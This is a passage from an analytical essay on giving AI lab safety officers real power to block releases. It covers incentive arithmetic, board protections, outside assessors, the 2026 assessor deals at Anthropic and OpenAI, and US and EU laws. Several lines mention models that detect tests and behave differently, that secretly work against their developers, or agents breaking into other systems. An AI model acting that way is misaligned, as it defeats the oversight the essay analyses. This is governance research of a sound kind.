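The labs' problem is also harder because their safety officers have less outside backing. A Boeing inspector acts for an agency that can stop deliveries, and bank supervisors examine banks' books. No American agency has to certify an AI model before a lab sells it. OpenAI's Foundation committee comes closest to having such backing, through its agreements with two state attorneys general. Boeing's history suggests that even a strong regulator can't protect inspectors whose pay and careers the company still controls,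 so a lab's officer who is under the same control and has no regulator's backing is in a worse position than the inspectors were in 2016.

Labs also have no obvious equivalent of Posen's financial sector, where lenders wanted low inflation every year and had the money and contacts to insist on it. The people who would suffer most from a dangerous model mostly have no connection to the lab and no reason to follow an argument about thresholds. Some employees might fill this role, as the petition at OpenAI suggests, and so might large business customers who fear being hacked, although employees also own shares and customers also want the newest model.

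A safety delay also sets a company back more in a faster race. Boeing announced the 737 MAX in 2011, after Airbus had started selling a more fuel-efficient competitor, and the FAA certified it in 2017. An inspector who asked for two more months was asking for little relative to those six years, but at an AI lab two months can be the whole lead over a rival. Even so, a slower race may not help safety officers much, since Boeing had six years and only one serious competitor, and its inspectors still felt the pressure.

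Officials in a slower industry also have time to build a reputation. A full term for a US Federal Reserve governor is 14 years, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one year at a time.

Testing, however, is easier for AI labs than it was for NASA. Staff can run a test on the same model hundreds of times before anyone outside the lab uses it, whereas NASA flew the shuttle only a few times a year and couldn't repeat a launch to see what the foam would do. This advantage shrinks if models can detect tests and behave differently during them.

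Well-known safety researchers can also change employers easily, whereas a certification engineer who falls out with Boeing has few other makers of large aircraft to work for. But safety staff who want to be included in launch decisions have the same reason as the bank risk managers to play down caution, and may start to present themselves as helping products ship.

The most useful difference may be that a lab can release part of a model. NASA had to launch the shuttle or leave it on the ground, but OpenAI could release Astra and hold back its most advanced hacking abilities. Suppose, in the worked example with the rival ahead, the officer blocks only the dangerous abilities, and the limited version still earns 70 of the 100 and avoids the harm. The leaders could gain only 30 by overruling the officer, which is less than the 40 they would expect to lose, so they would do better to accept the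 refusal even if k is zero. Partial release works only if the lab can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest and keep users from getting around the limits. It doesn't help with a model that anyone can download, or with one that is dangerous while it is still in training.

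## What would make an officer's refusal hard to overrule?

In the worked example, leaders whose rival is ahead gain 40 by shipping over the officer's refusal. A lab or a government can change that result by putting a more cautious person in the job (a higher w), reducing the career damage from refusing (d), raising what the leaders lose by overruling (k), making breaches more visible so that they do more harm to the lab's reputation (R), or shrinking the gain from racing (g). Most proposals change only one or two of these. For example, a lab could pay its officer a generous fixed salary and still have a chief executive who ships despite the officer's refusal.

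### Protections a lab could adopt by itself

A lab could have an independent committee of its board appoint the officer, and require the committee's consent to remove them. Suppose the leaders think they have a 30% chance of persuading the committee to remove an officer who has refused a release. They would gain 40 if they succeeded and lose 20 in goodwill if they failed. On average, trying would lose them 2 (0.3 × 40 - 0.7 × 20 = -2), so they leave the officer alone even though the committee might have agreed.

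The committee would probably also choose a more cautious officer than the chief executive would, unless the chief executive picks the committee. The lab would have to get the committee's consent to change the officer's pay, budget or duties, as well as to dismiss the officer. Boeing's managers could move inspectors to other work without firing them, and NASA's shuttle managers funded the safety work on their own programme.

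Fixed terms lower d, but an officer who wants a second term has a reason to please the leaders as the first ends. A single term of perhaps four years would avoid that and outlast several generations of models. The officer would still need another job afterwards, so the lab could promise a year's salary at the end of the term. But a lab might be stuck with a poor officer in a field that changes every few months. The committee could keep the right to dismiss an officer for incompetence or misconduct, provided it published the reason.

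Pay is easier to fix. The lab could swap the officer's shares for cash or a diversified fund when it appoints them. The officer from the earlier example, who stood to lose $200,000 if a delay hurt the share price, would lose nothing. But colleagues who kept their shares might become much richer, so the lab would probably have to offer a high salary to attract a good candidate.

A written record of overruled objections raises k. Suppose overruling a refusal would lose the lab 60 in trust if outsiders heard about it, but they hear about only one case in four. The leaders then expect to lose 15, and refusals stand only up to g = 75. If the lab has to publish every case, the leaders expect to lose the full 60, and refusals stand up to g = 120.

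Publishing every case might also discourage formal refusals. If a written objection will become public, leaders will press the officer to settle the matter in conversation first. The record should therefore begin when the officer first raises a concern, even if only the board committee sees those early entries.

An escape clause with a single k can't both let the leaders overrule the officer when better tests show less danger and stop them when the only change is a rival's launch. A lab could let its leaders overrule the officer fairly easily if they publish new evidence about the danger, together with the officer's reply, before the release. Without new evidence, they would need a unanimous vote of the board committee. If k were about 20 with new evidence and 150 without it, the leaders would overrule in the earlier example where better tests showed less danger and they gained 70, but not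 in the one where only a rival had launched and they gained 140. Someone other than the leaders should judge whether the evidence is really new.

### A named person, a date, a number and a tested stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that labs publicly answer three questions so that outsiders can tell whether such protections are real. Who inside the lab can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the lab checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

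A lab's answer counts only if it names a person, gives the date the arrangement took effect, includes a number that someone else can measure, and describes a stop that someone has used or has tested under independent observation. A lab that has never stopped anything can still meet this standard if it says so.

They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after being challenged. A count of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops could mean a vigilant officer or careless engineers. Counting changed decisions also captures some of the problems an officer gets fixed before a formal refusal is needed, though a lab could inflate the count with trivial changes.

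OpenAI's 2025 framework would probably fail this test. It gives the final decision to the chief executive or their designee, and it has a date. But OpenAI hasn't published how often its leaders rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and it didn't say who decided to slow its work on Astra. Anthropic has a named officer, but outsiders don't know how many decisions changed because the officer objected. Either lab could also run a drill in which the officer, without warning, orders engineers to halt a training run and an observer times how long they take to obey.

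Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest three measures. The first is a written record before every important decision, showing who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether the decision was reversible. The public would see a summary that named any leader who overrode a warning, but the record would protect the identity of the person who gave it.

They would also put a supervisor inside each lab, with an employee's access and the power to halt a short list of things, such as a very large training run or the release of agents from a test environment. The labs would pay into a common fund, so that no lab paid its own supervisor. The third measure is to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a prewritten rule on what the team must finish before the lab takes its next step.

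A lab could publish its record, its two times and its rule without anyone else's agreement, but a supervisor with the power to stop work needs a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that such a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a lab facing the loss of years of work could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They therefore propose that the contract take effect only once an agreed number of labs have signed, so that the first to sign doesn't lose ground to its rivals. In the longer run, they think only legislation will bind an unwilling lab.

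Their evidence that any of this would work is thin. They collected fifty older mechanisms, from the veto of the Roman tribunes to car recalls, but they chose these as illustrations and didn't compare them with similar cases that lacked such a mechanism. Three of them disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review. I'd still use the four-part test, because an outsider can apply it in an afternoon and a lab can't pass it just by describing its values.

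### Who should choose and pay an outside assessor?

There is much better evidence on how to keep an outside checker honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to choose and pay an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative on about half of 473 factories for two years.

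In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a flat fee from a common pool. Engineers then measured the pollution again at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over a limit. The factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut it most. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people.

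Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. The regulator could also punish or close a factory, which gave owners a reason to care what the auditor wrote. Auditors could check pollution against a numerical limit, whereas two honest assessors can disagree about whether an AI model is safe. But a second team can rerun a hacking test on the same model, so at least part of an AI assessor's work could be rechecked in the same way.

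In the lab's case, an honest assessor mainly protects the officer's evidence. Without an assessor, the leaders gain 60 by shipping if the officer hides a worrying result, and 40 if they ship openly. If an assessor would find the hidden result half the time, and the lab would then lose 20 for the broken promise and 60 for the concealment, the expected loss is 40. That reduces the gain from hiding the result to 20, so the leaders no longer have a reason to press the officer to hide it. They still gain 40 by shipping openly, and an assessor who can only report doesn't remove that gain unless the report makes outsiders punish the lab more.

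### The assessors of 2026

Anthropic made its first arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so that they can watch models in training, talk to staff directly and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

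That is generous access, but Anthropic chose its assessor and pays it, as the factories in Gujarat did with theirs. Anthropic and the assessor already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers said in a published letter that an assessor shouldn't have other significant business with the lab it assesses.

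Anthropic replies that nobody has settled how to fund this work or what assessors should see. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company told reporters that it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. It was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funds. So Anthropic agrees with the Gujarat researchers about the long-term goal, but it hasn't given a date for reaching it.

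OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. The terms give them much less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised outside evaluators in September.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI chooses which staff they may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An officer whose warning had been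 ignored would probably have left some record of it there.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms and points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An officer would most need outside support on that question. METR will study one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only inside the company. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

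Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the terms support much of its criticism. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety staff OpenAI had fired weeks earlier, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

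OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. The terms contain a few real protections. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

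Timing is another weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Security researchers routinely do this for software flaws, which is sensible when publication would help an attacker. But if a lab plans to launch in three weeks, a finding that becomes public in three months can't support the officer's refusal. An assessor could instead tell the board committee immediately and the public later.

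Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given an assessor the power to stop anything. Anthropic has promised better access, and OpenAI has chosen several assessors with fewer commercial ties. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies or their executives, although critics have questioned its links to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### What the accord and the laws add

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president.

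A lab that carried this out properly would have a reporting line from its safety staff to directors that bypasses the chief executive. That would be an improvement at most labs, since most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored zero on internal audit. But the accord is voluntary, and none of the four layers includes an express right to halt a model. The committee could get a problem fixed after the launch and still comply with the accord.

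The laws are firmer, though they differ in what they demand of the people inside a lab.

| Rule | What it asks for inside the lab | Who enforces it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A team that checks the controls, and a board committee that receives its reports | Nobody | 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers internal governance, an anonymous reporting channel, and no retaliation against covered staff | The state attorney general, and covered staff who sue over retaliation | 1 January 2026 |
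| New York's RAISE Act | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | The state attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Named responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and auditing serious risks | The EU's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

California's SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger, and every three months they must send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. Brookings'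 *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to make voluntary promises enforceable by the state.

SB 53 penalises a lab that breaks its own published framework, though it doesn't require the lab to have a safety officer with a veto. If a lab wrote in its framework that no model ships without the officer's signature, shipping one without it would violate state law. A lab could choose to raise k this way. It could also avoid the risk by keeping its framework vague, and the law gives it some reason to do so.

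The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate reported in May 2026, so most of the effect on k would have to come from the lawsuit and the publicity. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check whether labs comply and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

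The whistleblower protection could matter more to an officer. Once an employee shows that the company retaliated, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons, and a court may make it pay the employee's legal fees, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. At g = 100, an officer with w = 3 who expects to lose d = 60 by refusing approves the release, because 140 - 60 is only 80. If a lawsuit would probably recover half the loss, d falls to 30 and the officer refuses.

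*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety officer, but probably not someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. The law also excludes contractors from outside assessors, because they aren't employees. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with creating a secure channel for concerns and making companies tell staff their rights. But the law protects people who report a danger, which isn't quite the same as protecting an officer who refuses to sign. An officer would be wise to put the reasons for a refusal in writing to a superior, so that the refusal is also a report.

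New York's law resembles California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such laws mostly raise R by making a broken promise easier to see. They do little to raise w, because the lab still chooses its own officer.

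The EU's code of practice is the most specific about how a lab should be organised. A lab that signs it must give one part of its leadership the job of overseeing serious risks, make particular executives responsible for managing them, and put at least one senior person in charge of monitoring them. That person must not also run the activities that create the risk, such as research or product development. The code also asks for independent internal audit, protection from retaliation, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking.

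The rule about separate jobs fits poorly with OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one vice president, though OpenAI could comply by giving the monitoring role to someone else. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the code, and Meta has refused. Signing is voluntary, but complying with the AI Act is not. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which for Anthropic would be around $1.4 billion, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. An officer who says no is therefore also warning the company's leaders that going ahead could lose it a lot of money.

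*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's lighter approach on the grounds that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies some means of checking it. The report concedes that California still needs a stronger system of assessment. That weakness is serious for the officer, because the state currently takes much more of what companies disclose on trust than it verifies.

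California is trying to correct this. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. In November, he recommended that the state set basic safety standards itself, require independent tests during training as well as before release, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that he also wants power to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The November recommendations are not law, but they would let the state stop a training run, which most officers can't do.

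ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general has also sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control and blaming a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. If labs expect lawsuits like this after an accident, h goes up, and their leaders have more reason to listen to the safety officer beforehand.

A law that binds every lab also lowers g, because rivals have to slow down too. Once g is below 60, the officer's refusal stands even with no override cost. State laws can't bind a lab that sells nothing in the state, and no American law yet limits how fast a lab may go.

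Insurers could add pressure without waiting for a regulator. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that an insurer can inspect a lab, charge it more for risky behaviour and refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a lab careless. If a policy covers 30 of the lab's expected loss of 40, the leaders' gain from shipping rises from 40 to 70, unless the insurer charges for the extra risk. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the arrangement would work best if governments required a few large labs to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, preferably one the labs jointly own.

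### What these protections cost

More checks mean more false alarms. Suppose an officer, a board committee and an outside assessor must all approve a release, and each independently catches 70% of dangerous models but wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. Together they would miss fewer than 3% of the dangerous models and hold up 27% of the safe ones. If all three rely on the same test report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the extra approvals will catch far fewer dangerous models.

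Some delays are dangerous. If an agent is breaking into another company's systems, staff should be able to stop it without convening a committee. A lab could let one person halt an activity immediately and require several people to agree before it restarts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. A release that fixes a security flaw needs quick approval, which is one of the better uses of an escape clause.

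Holding people personally responsible can also make them too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An officer who expects blame for every accident, but none for blocking a useful model, may act as if w were 10. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge whether the officer considered the evidence properly, not how the release turned out. This helps, but a review after a disaster will almost always find a warning that somebody should have taken more seriously.

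Staff can also complete all the paperwork without making anything safer. In an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that outside evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless labs have to fix what assessors find. Trout notes that some insurers have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Compliance work that doesn't shrink with a company's size also burdens small developers more than the largest labs, which could leave fewer competitors in the market.

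Outside bodies may also lack the capacity to check a lab properly. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered worse than a person's.

Outsiders also have their own careers and employers. By the time the Carnegie report appeared, one of its authors had moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the labs' incident reports. A third worked at Transluce, and an adviser to the report had joined OpenAI. These ties don't make the report biased, since few people understand the subject well enough to write it. But someone who might want a job at a lab next year has a small d of their own when they criticise that lab.

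Government bodies can be pressured too. The US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models has recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials cited in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had only an acting head since. It has stopped publishing its reports on models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

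With that turnover of directors, the centre would do badly on the measure of independence that best predicted inflation in developing countries, and a president who wants American labs to stay ahead has a stake in its findings. Some people think being closer to the White House could bring the centre more attention and money, but a lab's officer who relied on it alone could lose that support in a single reshuffle. An officer would be safer with several backers, as long as at least one of them can do more than publish a report. A regulator in another jurisdiction, a nonprofit with its own money and an insurer, for example, are less likely to come under the same pressure at the same time.
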